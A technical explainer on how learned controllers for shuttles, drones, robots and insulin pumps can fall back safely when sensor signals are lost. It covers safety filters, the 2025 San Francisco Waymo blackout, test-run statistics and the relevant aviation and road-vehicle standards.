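The rule "when in doubt, stop" suits machines that can stop with almost no harm. If an unnecessary stop does a thousandth of the harm of driving on with a bad signal, the shuttle should stop once there is a 0.1% chance that the signal is bad. If it does half as much harm, the shuttle should stop only when the signal is more likely bad than good.

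### Machines that have no off position

Cutting the power is the simplest way to stop a robot, but it works badly on one that needs its motors to stay upright. Peri and colleagues show that Cassie, a two-legged robot, topples if it is shut down after losing its left shin sensor. It falls immediately if the power is cut during a squat. With a policy trained by modality dropout, Cassie kept walking without the sensor, with nearly its normal gait.

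This is a strong argument against cutting the power, but not against stopping. The comparison omits a third option, which would be to slow down, stand still and sit under control. Peri and colleagues describe a safe shutdown as a challenging control task in its own right. The policy that performs it would also have to work without the shin sensor.

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, gives a definition of a safe resting state that covers both kinds of machine. If f(x, u) is the state that follows state x under command u, a safe equilibrium point is a pair (x, u) for which

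x = f(x, u), and x is safe

The command keeps the machine where it is. For the shuttle, the state x is "stationary" and the command u is "brakes on". A walking robot can stand upright, a quadcopter can hover and a swimming robot can tread water.

Some of these equilibria are unstable, so a tiny push is enough to move the machine away from them. A pole balanced on a cart stays up only while a controller uses measurements to keep correcting it. Similarly, if a hovering drone loses the sensor that measures its tilt, hovering stops being a safe state, even though the air and the motors haven't changed. A list of a machine's safe states should therefore include the signals that each one requires.

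An aeroplane cannot safely come to rest until it is on the ground, because its wings need moving air to produce lift. The nearest equivalent is steady flight at a pitch and thrust known to be safe, followed by a landing. When Air France 447 lost its airspeed readings, the pilots needed to establish steady flight themselves because the automation did not do it.

### How long the shuttle can wait

Even if a safe state exists, it can become unreachable. Suppose the shuttle loses its position sensor in a tunnel. Passengers can get out only where the doors line up with an emergency exit, so the controller must know the shuttle's position to within 1.5 m when it stops. The controller can still estimate the distance travelled from the wheel speed, which may be wrong by up to 2%.

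At 10 m/s, a 2% error adds 0.2 m of position error every second. The shuttle has an emergency brake, stronger than its ordinary brakes, that slows it by 3 m/s². A stop then takes 10/3 = 3.3 s and covers 10²/(2 × 3) = 16.7 m, which adds another 0.33 m of error. The latest time to start braking is

(1.5 − 0.33) / 0.2 ≈ 5.8 s

after the last good position reading. Any time the monitor spends on confirming the fault comes out of those 5.8 s. If it takes 2 s, 3.8 s remain. The last reading may also have been off by 0.3 m, the sensor's ordinary noise, and allowing for that shortens the 5.8 s to 4.3 s.

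The same limit is easier to remember as a distance. Since the error is 2% of the distance covered, it reaches 1.5 m after 75 m at any speed. Slowing down gives the shuttle more time before it reaches the limit, but hardly any more distance. If there is an exit within 75 m, the shuttle should stop there. Otherwise, it must either stop immediately in the wrong place or drive on with a growing error until it passes something it can use to find its position, such as a beacon.

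The 2% also assumes that the wheels roll. Hard braking can make them slide, and a locked wheel reads zero while the shuttle is still moving. If the wheels locked for the second half of the stopping distance, the measured distance would be more than 8 m too short. Braking gently would avoid this. With the ordinary brakes, at 2 m/s², the shuttle would have to start braking by 5.0 s instead of 5.8 s, which seems a small loss of time.

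Past a certain point no action helps. Nakamura and colleagues use a standard calculation to find the states from which failure is unavoidable. Let ℓ(s) be a safety margin that is negative in a failed state, such as a collision. Then

V(s) = min { ℓ(s), max over actions a of V(f(s, a)) }

V(s) is the smallest margin the machine will have from state s onward if it takes the best possible actions. If V(s) is negative, the machine will fail whatever it does, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. For example, a shuttle moving at 10 m/s with only its ordinary brakes needs 25 m to stop. If an obstacle is 20 m ahead, V is already negative, and the shuttle will hit the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s. A fallback therefore has to take over while V is still positive, and a controller that has lost its position signal has to assume the lowest V consistent with its remaining information.

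### A fallback that works without the lost signal

Engineers often handle this with a Simplex arrangement, which has three parts. A main controller, here the learned policy, does the normal work. A fallback controller, simple enough to analyse thoroughly, can bring the plant to a safe state. A monitor selects which controller to use at each step. The main controller can be as complicated as its designers like, because safety depends on the fallback controller and the monitor.

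Bastani's model predictive shielding works in a similar way and spells out the monitor's test. At each step the software:

1. predicts the state that the learned policy's action would lead to;
2. simulates the backup policy from that state for up to N steps;
3. allows the learned action if the backup reaches a safe equilibrium without passing through an unsafe state, and otherwise uses the backup policy now.

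Suppose the shuttle is 26.5 m from an obstacle and the policy proposes to hold 10 m/s. The next step would leave 25.5 m, which is just enough distance to stop, so the monitor allows it. One step later, the same proposal would leave 24.5 m, so the monitor brakes instead. The shuttle does not have to stop completely, because control returns to the learned policy as soon as its proposals pass the test again.

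Bastani proves that this keeps the machine safe forever if it starts at a safe equilibrium. The proof assumes that the software has an exact model of the machine and perceives its surroundings accurately, including the positions of obstacles. A lost signal breaks the second assumption, and can break it for the policy, the monitor and the fallback at once. If all three use the same position sensor and it sticks, the monitor will approve a dangerous action because, in its simulation, the machine stops well short of an obstacle that is actually much closer.

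The fallback must therefore work without whatever has been lost, so a machine may need several.

| Signal lost | Fallback that still works | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel speed | Brake at the planned place, using a speed worked out from positions | Slower to correct errors |
| Position | Stop within 75 m, using a distance worked out from wheel speed | The error grows with distance |
| Both | Apply the brakes and keep them on | No choice of stopping place |

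The last fallback uses no measurements, so no sensor fault can disable it. Because it is also the crudest, a designer would want to use it only when the other two are unavailable.

### San Francisco, December 2025

A driverless car can stop almost anywhere, but stopping in some places can be hazardous to other drivers. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reports that at dead traffic lights, some robotaxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, put on their hazard lights and stopped before the intersection. Others stopped in the middle of it, and human drivers had to swerve around them.

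The cars' own sensors were working, but the cars had lost an outside signal, the traffic light. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that their fallback is to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but that they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. The car waits until the employee answers. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the system worked for the first few hours. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) says the trouble began at about 5 p.m., when requests far exceeded their usual number and answers slowed down. The company suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

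Such a backlog can build quickly. Suppose 20 employees are on duty and each answer takes 30 s, so they can handle 40 requests a minute. If 60 arrive each minute, then after ten minutes 200 cars are waiting, and a new request will take five minutes to reach an employee. (These figures are invented. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gives the real totals as 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide.) A staff of that size is enough as long as cars need help independently of each other, which is no longer the case when a power cut leaves them all needing help in the same hour.

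Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, under the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. One car could stop several times, so some reports were wrong to say that more than 1,500 cars had stalled. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve the car. Waymo points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

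According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, at least three of the cars obstructed emergency services. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and firefighters were blocked at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Each car's decision to wait was defensible by itself. One car waiting at a dark intersection is a nuisance, but hundreds can close the roads that ambulances need. The harm from one more stop therefore depends on how many other cars have stopped, which no car can measure with its own sensors.

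Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard if the software and the remote staff treat every car as independent.

The fallback also depended on a signal, the employee's confirmation, that became scarce for the same reason as the original signal, which is the weakness a Simplex design is supposed to avoid. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks. Waymo blames the backlog rather than lost connections, but a longer power cut could easily produce both.

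The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars could usually handle a dark signal, but some of them had presumably waited for confirmation first, so the figure doesn't measure how safely they would have crossed without it. Limiting the wait would be safer than letting the cars cross without asking. A car with no answer after 30 s, say, could turn off the main road and park. Waymo eventually did something close to this with the whole fleet, directing the cars to pull over and then bringing them back to their depots in waves. It could have done so earlier. At a city hearing in March 2026, reported by The Voice of San Francisco, the company said that it had not paused at once because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations. The utility's forecasts of when power would return had also been too optimistic.

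Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. Both should help in the next power cut, but they help less when the cause is something nobody has marked on the map. In November 2026 the company paused its San Francisco service again after several cars that couldn't get through flooded streets caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

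### Control barrier functions

If stopping is impossible or harmful, the machine has to continue more cautiously. One way to define "cautiously" is with a control barrier function. This is a function h of the state that is zero or positive in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one, so it measures the margin left. The discrete-time condition is

h(s(k+1)) ≥ (1 − γ) h(s(k)), with γ between 0 and 1

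At each step the margin may shrink by at most a fraction γ, so a smaller γ makes the condition stricter. If the margin starts at zero or above, it can never become negative, so a machine that always meets the condition never leaves the safe set.

For the shuttle, h can be the distance d to an obstacle. The shuttle covers 0.1v in a step, so the condition becomes 0.1v ≤ γd. With γ = 0.02, this means v ≤ 0.2d, the same kind of speed limit that Yang and colleagues used in training their humanoid. To stay within this limit, the shuttle has to decelerate at 0.2v. At 10 m/s that is 2 m/s², the most its ordinary brakes can deliver. With worn brakes, the shuttle would reach a point where no available command satisfied the condition, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

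The guarantee also requires the true d. If the estimate could be 1.5 m too long, a cautious designer would have the filter assume the worst case and use d − 1.5, the shortest distance to the danger that the readings allow. This lowers the speed limit by 0.3 m/s.

### Telling the policy that things are worse

*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) compares two ways of using a worst-case estimate. Zongo and Wei simulated about 65 delivery drones at a time on crossing and merging routes over a city. Once a second, a learned policy on each drone could hold the drone's speed or raise or lower it by 2.57 m/s. The policy was trained with accurate positions. They counted a near mid-air collision whenever two drones came within 100 m of each other.

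They then degraded the satellite positioning. If s is the true state, the drone observes

o = (1 − R) s + R ξ

where R runs from 0 (perfect data) to 1, and ξ is a false state chosen to hide the danger. It can differ from the truth by at most 60 m in each direction and 2 m/s in speed. Buildings that reflect satellite signals can cause errors of that size, though a reflection doesn't aim to deceive, so this is a harsh test.

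The real R is unknown in flight, so the engineer picks an assumed value, R_max. The software then finds the most dangerous traffic situation that fits the observation. For R_max = 0.7, it moves each drone in a pair 0.7 × 60 = 42 m towards the other, so a drone that appears to be 250 m ahead is treated as being 166 m ahead. It also adjusts both speeds so that the gap closes faster.

The observation filter gives this worst-case picture to the policy and lets the policy decide. The action filter gives the policy the ordinary observation, then checks its action against a barrier function in the worst-case picture:

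h = (distance² − 100²) + α × (distance × speed of separation)

The speed of separation is negative when the drones are moving closer together, and α sets the weight of that speed. If the action would violate the barrier condition, the filter replaces it with the nearest action that satisfies the condition.

Suppose the worst-case picture has a drone 250 m behind another and closing at 20 m/s. With α = 5 s, h is 62,500 − 10,000 − 25,000 = 27,500. Zongo and Wei set γ to 0.2, so h must be at least 22,000 a second later. Holding speed would reduce h to 19,900, which is too low, while slowing down by one step would reduce it only to about 23,800. The filter would therefore change "hold" to "slow down".

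The table gives near mid-air collisions per episode for the policy alone and with the observation filter, at R_max = 0.7 and α = 5 s.

| Degradation R | Policy alone | With worst-case picture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Average of all levels tested | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The observation filter cut near collisions by about 90% and raised the average closest distance between drones from 250 to 375 m. It worked even at R = 1, where the true errors were larger than those assumed in the filter's design. The action filter made almost no difference in the main comparison. It did somewhat better with α = 1 s but was worse than no filter with α = 20 s. The observation filter gave similar results for every α.

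With perfect data, there were 0.02 near collisions per episode without the observation filter and 0.08 with it. At 100 episodes per configuration, that is about 2 events against 8, which could be chance. A real increase is plausible, because a drone that slows down for a danger that isn't there may get in the way of the one behind it. With R_max set to 0.1, the filter gave little protection once R reached 0.25, and with R_max set to 1.0, it caused false alarms when the data were good. An engineer could switch the filter on only when satellite reception is poor, but then its protection would depend on detecting the poor reception.

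Zongo and Wei explain the difference between the two filters by how far ahead each one plans. The barrier condition covers a single second, but the policy has learned manoeuvres that take many seconds and involve several drones, and an override partway through can ruin the manoeuvre. With R_max at 1.0 and little real degradation, the action filter overrode almost every decision without improving safety. The observation filter leaves the manoeuvre to the policy and only makes the policy start it earlier.

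This explanation fits the results, but the filter in this experiment was a weak example of an action filter. Its barrier function was designed by hand and added after training, and it could make only coarse corrections because it had only three actions to choose from. Zongo and Wei acknowledge this and point to other work that trains the barrier and the policy together. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also found that their drone did better when it had trained with its filter.

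The strongest argument for action filters is that they can carry a formal guarantee that doesn't depend on what the policy has learned. Zongo and Wei accept that this may justify using an action filter where a regulator demands proof. The observation filter has no such guarantee, because it is only as safe as the policy's response to the observation it receives, which could be unlike anything in training.

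But a guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. In the simulation, the action filter nearly always found an action that satisfied the barrier condition, yet near collisions still happened, so some assumption must have failed. It may be the filter's one-second forecast, which treats the other drone's speed as fixed even though that drone is also making decisions. Both filters also rely on correct headings, and an attacker who could falsify them might make a head-on approach look like a harmless crossing.

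For a machine that can't stop, the worst-case picture is an attractive way to degrade gracefully because it needs no retraining or second controller, and performance falls gradually as R_max increases. Zongo and Wei didn't measure how much longer the flights took. The method also needs an observation to start from. If a drone's position readings stopped altogether, the possible error would grow every second, like the shuttle's, and the worst case would soon be a collision in every direction.

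### An insulin pump without glucose readings

The same problem arises with automated insulin pumps. A sensor under the skin estimates the wearer's glucose, typically every five minutes, and the pump adjusts the insulin dose to match. If the readings stop, continuing to deliver insulin risks giving too much, which can cause a dangerous fall in glucose within the hour. Stopping it altogether is also unsafe, because over several hours acids build up in the blood and can kill a person with type 1 diabetes.

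The usual solution is a staged fallback. The pump tolerates a short gap in glucose readings, then stops adjusting insulin automatically and delivers a fixed background rate that the wearer and a clinician set in advance. It also sounds an alert so that the wearer can check the sensor or measure glucose from a drop of blood. The background rate needs no glucose reading, so it meets the main requirement for a Simplex fallback.

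Like the shuttle, the pump can tolerate a lost signal only for a limited time. Suppose the last reading was 120 mg/dL and glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, which is fast. It will reach 70, the usual threshold for low glucose, in 25 minutes, or five missed readings. Dosing on the old reading for an hour could therefore do serious harm. But radio links drop out so often that abandoning automatic control after a single missed reading would interrupt it constantly.

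The fixed rate is predictable but performs less well. It can't respond to a meal or a run, and it is only as good as its settings, which may be months old. But it keeps the wearer reasonably safe until somebody acts on the alert. A Waymo car waiting for an answer had no equivalent fallback, so it could do nothing useful and was in the way.

### Handing over to a person

Most fallbacks rely on a person as the last step, and designers often assume that person will react faster and know more than anyone could. If the shuttle had an attendant who needed 8 s to look up, understand the alarm and brake, its position error would reach 8 × 0.2 + 0.33 = 1.93 m, exceeding the 1.5 m limit even though the attendant had made no mistake.

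The shuttle can give the attendant more time by slowing down first. Braking at 3 m/s² from 10 to 3 m/s takes 2.3 s and 15.2 m. Stopping from 3 m/s takes another 1.5 m, which leaves 58.3 m of the 75 m available, or 19.4 s at 3 m/s. The attendant then has almost 22 s to respond instead of 5.8 s. If nobody responds by then, the shuttle should stop by itself. The attendant may choose a better action than this fallback, but the design doesn't rely on a response.

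It is harder to give operators context than time. The pilots of Air France 447 had minutes to respond, but the cockpit displayed no message that their airspeed was unreliable. Waymo's remote staff work in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, and a San Francisco supervisor asked at the hearing how people in those places could assess an emergency in the city. The company replied that their location had made no difference, which may well be true of a single intersection. But no individual operator had an overview of the whole city, including its fires, closed roads and other stranded cars.

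In practice, some of the problem fell to first responders, who had even fewer means of solving it than the cars did. Firefighters can phone Waymo and ask an operator to move a stalled car, but KQED reports that they can't always get through and that the operator sometimes can't move the car. During the power cut, the city's emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. First responders moved two of the cars themselves. Since July 2026, a state law has required driverless-vehicle companies to staff a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds.

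Answering an alarm quickly helps only if the person who answers can act on it. For the shuttle, a useful alarm would include the name of the missing signal, the action the shuttle is already taking and the time the attendant has left to change it: "Position lost. Slowing to 3 m/s. Stopping in 20 seconds unless you take over."

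## Testing and certifying graceful degradation

The shuttle's designer has a fallback for each lost signal and must now show that the fallbacks work, which takes at least five measurements.

| Measurement | On the shuttle |
|---|---|
| Performance after a loss | Trip time and stopping accuracy |
| Safety violations | Runs that end in a collision or in a stop where passengers can't get out |
| Detection time | From the fault to the alarm |
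| Time to a safe state | From the alarm until the shuttle is stationary at an exit |
| Cost when nothing is wrong | Longer trips and unnecessary stops with every sensor working |

The designer needs separate results for each signal, each kind of fault and several durations. Short outages should be tested separately because each one makes the controller switch twice, to the fallback and back. Unnecessary stops also need to be measured, though they are easy to neglect. A shuttle that makes 200 trips a day and stops unnecessarily on 1% of them will strand passengers about twice a day, and the operator may eventually switch the monitor off.

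The slowest detection and response times matter more than the average. When the shuttle loses its position in the tunnel, it has 5.8 s to start braking. A monitor that usually takes 2 s but takes 7 s in one run out of 20 has a good average. In those slow runs, however, the position error grows to 1.7 m, which exceeds the 1.5 m limit. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle safety standard, calls the time between a fault and the resulting hazard the fault-tolerant time interval, and detection and response must both be completed within it.

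Average reward can rank policies in the wrong order. Suppose two policies each have 20 sensors and earn 1,000 per trip when all of them work. Policy A still earns 1,000 when any one of 19 sensors fails, but it crashes and earns nothing when the other one fails. Policy B earns 900 whichever sensor fails. Averaged over the 20 possible failures, A earns 950 and B earns 900, so A looks better. If one sensor fails on 1% of trips, the averages over all trips are 999.5 and 999.0, so the crash barely affects A's score. Reporting the reward for the worst sensor failure and counting crashes separately would reveal the problem.

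### Injecting faults

Engineers usually test how a controller handles sensor failure by injecting faults. In a simulator, software overwrites a reading before the policy receives it. This is cheap and harmless, and engineers can run the same trip with and without the fault. But the simulated fault is only as realistic as its designer's idea of how the sensor fails.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the real control computer to a simulated plant, so engineers can unplug a cable or overload the network. This catches mistakes in the software between the sensor and the policy. Suppose that software takes 0.3 s to mark the wheel speed as absent and supplies zeros in the meantime. The policy then receives three readings of 0 m/s with nothing to mark them as invalid. If the shuttle accelerates at 2 m/s² in response, it gains 0.6 m/s before the mask arrives. A simulation that sets the mask instantly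 would miss this fault.

Field tests include everything the simulator left out, but they are slow and can be dangerous. Injecting faults only into the detector's readings, as on the F-8, safely measures detection time. It can't test a policy's response, because the policy's mistakes never move the aircraft and so never affect the next reading. Testing the response requires letting the policy control the vehicle, at first slowly and on a closed track. There will usually be too few of these tests to estimate a small failure probability, so they are probably best used to repeat some simulated cases and check the simulator's accuracy.

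### How many runs

If a policy fails with probability p after a given signal loss, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, this drops below 5% at n = 299, so about 300 failure-free runs show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1%. If one run fails, the same claim requires 473 runs in total.

A machine with 20 sensors has 20 possible single losses and 20 × 19/2 = 190 double losses. Testing all 210 cases at 300 runs each takes 63,000 runs. If each run lasts a minute, the tests would take about 44 days of continuous operation on a real shuttle, or under 11 hours in a simulator running 100 times faster than real time.

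That total is a minimum. The 95% confidence applies to each result separately, and to have 95% confidence in all 210 at once, the designer needs about 830 runs per case, or 175,000 in total. The minimum also assumes that every sensor fails in the same way. With five kinds of fault (lost, frozen, biased, drifting and delayed), there are 100 single cases and 190 × 25 = 4,750 double ones, which at 300 runs each require almost 1.5 million runs.

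The timing of the fault matters too. If faults start at random times in a 60 s trip, 300 runs will almost certainly include one that starts in any given second. But if the shuttle crashes only when the fault starts in one particular 0.1 s step, there is a 61% chance that none of the 300 runs will reveal it. Testers should add extra faults at moments they suspect are dangerous, such as the start of braking.

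### Faults that arrive together

Whether double losses need so many runs depends on how they arise. Suppose each sensor fails on one trip in 10,000 and the failures are independent. A given pair then fails on one trip in 100 million, and some pair among the 190 fails on about two trips in a million. Even if all of those trips ended in a crash, they would add only a tenth as much risk as the 20 single losses would if each led to a crash 1% of the time, so most of the 57,000 runs on pairs would be wasted.

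Sensors that share a part do not fail independently. If one power supply feeds five sensors and fails on one trip in 10,000, its failure is about 50 times as likely as all the independent losses of two sensors combined, and it removes all five readings at once. Shared air openings gave the F-8's two Mach meters the same error. Identical software can misread both sensors in a pair in the same way, even if engineers carefully separate the wiring.

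Listing what the sensors share is therefore more useful than listing pairs. Four power supplies and three shared pieces of software would add seven cases, or 2,100 runs. The list will probably be incomplete, so some random pairs are still worth testing.

### Choosing which sensors to duplicate

The same tests can help a designer decide which backup sensors to buy. *Optimizing Sensor Redundancy in Sequential Decision-Making Problems* (Nüßlein, Zorn and colleagues, 2024) presents SensorOpt, which it describes as the first method for choosing backup sensors for a trained policy. SensorOpt measures the average reward after the loss of each sensor and each pair of sensors, ignores triple losses, and combines the results with each sensor's failure probability. It then searches for the set of backups that raises the expected reward most within a budget. The value of two backups isn't the sum of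 their separate values, so the method also estimates how each pair interacts.

| Task | No backups | Backups chosen within the budget | Every sensor backed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole) | 424 | 493 | 499 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 1,979 | 2,674 | 3,221 |
| Robot arm (lift a cube) | 22.3 | 29.4 | 30.4 |

The last column exceeds the budget and is there for comparison. On the robot arm, a partial set of backups achieved 88% of the possible gain. On the four tasks small enough to check every combination, SensorOpt found the best one.

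Nüßlein and colleagues' method for choosing which sensors to back up has weaknesses as a safety tool. First, it compares sensors by the average effect of losing them. If losing one sensor always lowers the score by 100 points and losing another causes a 1,000-point crash 5% of the time, the average losses are 100 and 50, so the method would favor backing up the first sensor even though only losing the second causes a crash. Second, it assumes that a sensor and its backup fail independently, so that a backup reduces a failure probability of d to d². For d = 1 in 10,000, that is 1 in 100 million, but if 5% of failures disable both sensors, the true figure is about 500 times higher.

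The third is how it allocates test runs. After two runs of each case, it keeps choosing the case whose average reward moved most with its latest run. This method estimated the average rewards faster than sharing the runs equally did. But if a case's first two runs earn the same reward, its average doesn't move, and the case isn't tested again while any other average is still moving. A sensor loss that only rarely causes a crash could easily get no further tests. Designers who care most about the worst case could instead rank the sensors as ADMISSABLE does in training, by testing the policy without each input in turn.

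### Calculating how much error a policy tolerates

Tests cover only the cases that somebody runs. Formal analysis covers every case in a defined set, though only for a mathematical model of the machine. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, calculate how far a sensor can deteriorate before a given policy does unacceptably badly. Let Z₀ be the sensor's assumed probabilities of giving each reading in each state, and V(Z) the policy's expected reward when the true probabilities are Z. The engineer chooses the largest acceptable drop in reward, Δ, and the method finds

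the largest δ for which V(Z₀) − V(Z) ≤ Δ, for every Z within δ of Z₀

"Within δ" means that no probability differs from its assumed value by more than δ.

Suppose the shuttle's camera checks the track before departure and misses an obstacle 1% of the time. If there is an obstacle, the operator accepts at most a 2% chance that the shuttle sets off towards it. With a policy of leaving after one clear image, the miss rate can rise to 2% before the risk exceeds that limit, so δ is 0.01. With a policy that requires two clear images, the miss rate can rise to 14%, because 0.14² ≈ 0.02, so δ is 0.13.

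Increasing δ adds possible sensors without removing any, so the worst case cannot improve. The software can therefore search by repeatedly halving the range of δ, and 24 steps determine δ to within one part in ten million. Kraske and colleagues prove that the result meets the engineer's limit and lies within the search tolerance of the true maximum, provided that the software computes each worst case exactly. Their implementation approximates it very precisely, and they leave its convergence to the true maximum for future work.

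In one version, the sensor's errors may depend on what has happened so far, which gives a more cautious answer and is much faster. The other version assumes fixed error probabilities. The table gives solution times for two standard test problems. In RockSample, a rover uses a noisy sensor to decide which rocks to visit, and in Tiger, an agent listens to work out which of two doors hides a tiger.

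| Problem | States | Errors may depend on history | Errors fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RockSample, 5 × 5 grid | 801 | 1.7 s | 2 min |
| RockSample, 7 × 7 grid | 6,273 | 6 min | 3.5 h |
| RockSample, 8 × 8 grid | 16,385 | 31 min | Not reported |
| Tiger, 5 steps | 12 | Under 0.01 s | 5 min |
| Tiger, 6 steps | 14 | 0.01 s | Out of memory |

Tolerances varied widely between problems, and a designer could hardly have guessed the differences from the policies' normal scores. If the engineer accepted a 5% drop in reward, the RockSample policy on the 5 × 5 grid tolerated changes of 0.14 in the sensor's probabilities, while the Tiger policy tolerated only 0.003.

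A model of the shuttle with 1,000 positions and 25 speeds would have 25,000 states, somewhat more than the largest problem in the table. The bigger obstacle for learned controllers is that the method requires a policy with a finite number of memory states, and a recurrent network stores continuous numbers. Using the method would mean approximating the network first, and the guarantee would apply to the approximation, not the network itself.

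The set of errors also has gaps. A reading assumed to have zero probability stays at zero, so the calculation doesn't cover a dead camera if the model has no "missing image" reading. An engineer can add that reading with a small probability and specify what the policy does when it occurs. Persistent errors are harder to include. If dirt on the lens causes one miss, the next is almost certain. Its probability rises by 0.99, far more than the 0.13 that the two-image policy tolerates. V is an average, so if crashes are the concern, the engineer has to define the reward to measure only crashes.

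Formal analysis seems best suited to small parts of the system, such as the rule for departing or for switching to a fallback. Tests in a detailed simulator can then cover the complete policy.

### What the rules require

The rules closest to these problems come from aviation and road transport. In aviation, ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is a voluntary industry standard for run-time assurance, which is essentially the Simplex arrangement. The 2021 edition is still active and appears in a 2026 catalogue from JSA, the Japanese standards association. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) last updated its guidance on machine learning in 2024 and proposed formal specifications based on it in November 2025.

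For road vehicles, the current edition of ISO 26262 dates from 2018. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, has applied since January 2021 and has 57 parties (United Nations treaty record, 2020). Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the top speed it allows to 130 km/h (UNECE, *UN Regulation No. 157*, 2023).

A broader regulation for fully automated driving, No. 185, is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN vehicle forum approved it in June 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect after six months, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

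| Rules | Loss of an input | Fallback | Learned components |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269-21 | Indirectly, if the loss could take the aircraft outside its safe limits | Required | Yes, as functions for a monitor to contain |
| EASA guidance | Asks for checks that inputs match the conditions the system was designed for | Depends on the safety assessment | Yes, but not reinforcement learning |
| UN No. 157 | Yes | Required | Not specifically |
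| UN No. 185 | Yes, as one kind of fault | Required, in a form the manufacturer chooses | Not specifically |
| ISO 26262 | Yes, if a malfunction causes it | A safe state, or continued safe operation | Not specifically |

ISO 26262 covers only hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a camera that freezes. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as low sun dazzling a working camera. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles. A policy's response to bad images falls partly under all three, because a defect, a sensor limitation or a gap in the training data can each cause the same wrong action.

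The new UN rules define faults broadly, and draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* includes faults that give no warning signal but that a human driver would notice. The rules specify when the vehicle must fall back to a safer condition, but not how it must do so. The vehicle should end up stationary with its parking brake on, and another draft on GlobalAutoRegs gives examples ranging from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot. Each example involves a single vehicle, but the danger in San Francisco came from many cars stopping at once.

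The rules also set few numerical requirements. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is for countries such as the United States that don't use the UN's approval system. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the draft of this regulation contained no quantitative performance requirements. According to the session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both texts rely mainly on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a documented argument that the vehicle is safe) and reports from vehicles in use. A manufacturer therefore has to decide for itself whether 300 runs per lost sensor are enough, and defend that choice.

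The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, supported adopting the global text but complained, fairly, that it gives no clear benchmark for sufficient validation. It also objected to the requirement that automated driving "shall not cause collisions", partly because sensors can become obscured. This objection is weaker where a sensor loses its view gradually, since the vehicle can slow down as its view worsens, but a sudden loss at speed may leave no safe option. A limit on how often a vehicle may fail to reach a safe state after each kind of loss would be easier to test than an absolute ban on causing collisions.

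Reports from vehicles in use could supply evidence that tests can't. An August 2026 proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) revises the wording on when manufacturers must report a loss of redundancy. A car that has lost one of two duplicate sensors may still drive normally, so without a report nobody outside the company would know. Enough such reports would show how often both sensors fail together, and therefore whether the assumption that they fail independently holds.

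### Certifying only the monitor and the fallback

ASTM's standard is intended for functions that were not developed to traditional aerospace standards, and its keywords include deep neural networks and reinforcement learning. The components that constrain such a function must meet the level of assurance set by a safety assessment, but engineers do not have to prove the function itself safe in advance. This approach is attractive because the developer can retrain the policy without restarting certification if the certificate covers only the monitor and the fallback.

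The objection is that nobody then examines how the policy responds to bad inputs, although the safety of the whole machine depends on that response. Suppose the fallback fails once in 10,000 uses. If the policy triggers it once a year, the operator can expect a failure every 10,000 years. If a retrained policy handles a noisy sensor badly and triggers it ten times a day, the expected time between failures drops to less than three years, although the certified parts haven't changed. A certificate of this kind should therefore limit how often the fallback may operate and require the operator to report any breach of that limit.

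The policy also has to handle, without help, every wrong input that the monitor accepts. PROOF's gate, for example, missed 24% of the steps with new kinds of image corruption. On some machines the fallback is also a learned policy, such as the one that keeps Cassie walking without its shin sensors, so there is no simple controller to certify instead.

Run-time assurance is still a reasonable starting point, because a tested fallback is much better than an untested one. But the policy needs its own tests with the monitor switched off, repeated after each retraining. Testing 20 single-signal losses with 300 runs each takes 6,000 trips, or about an hour in the fast simulator.
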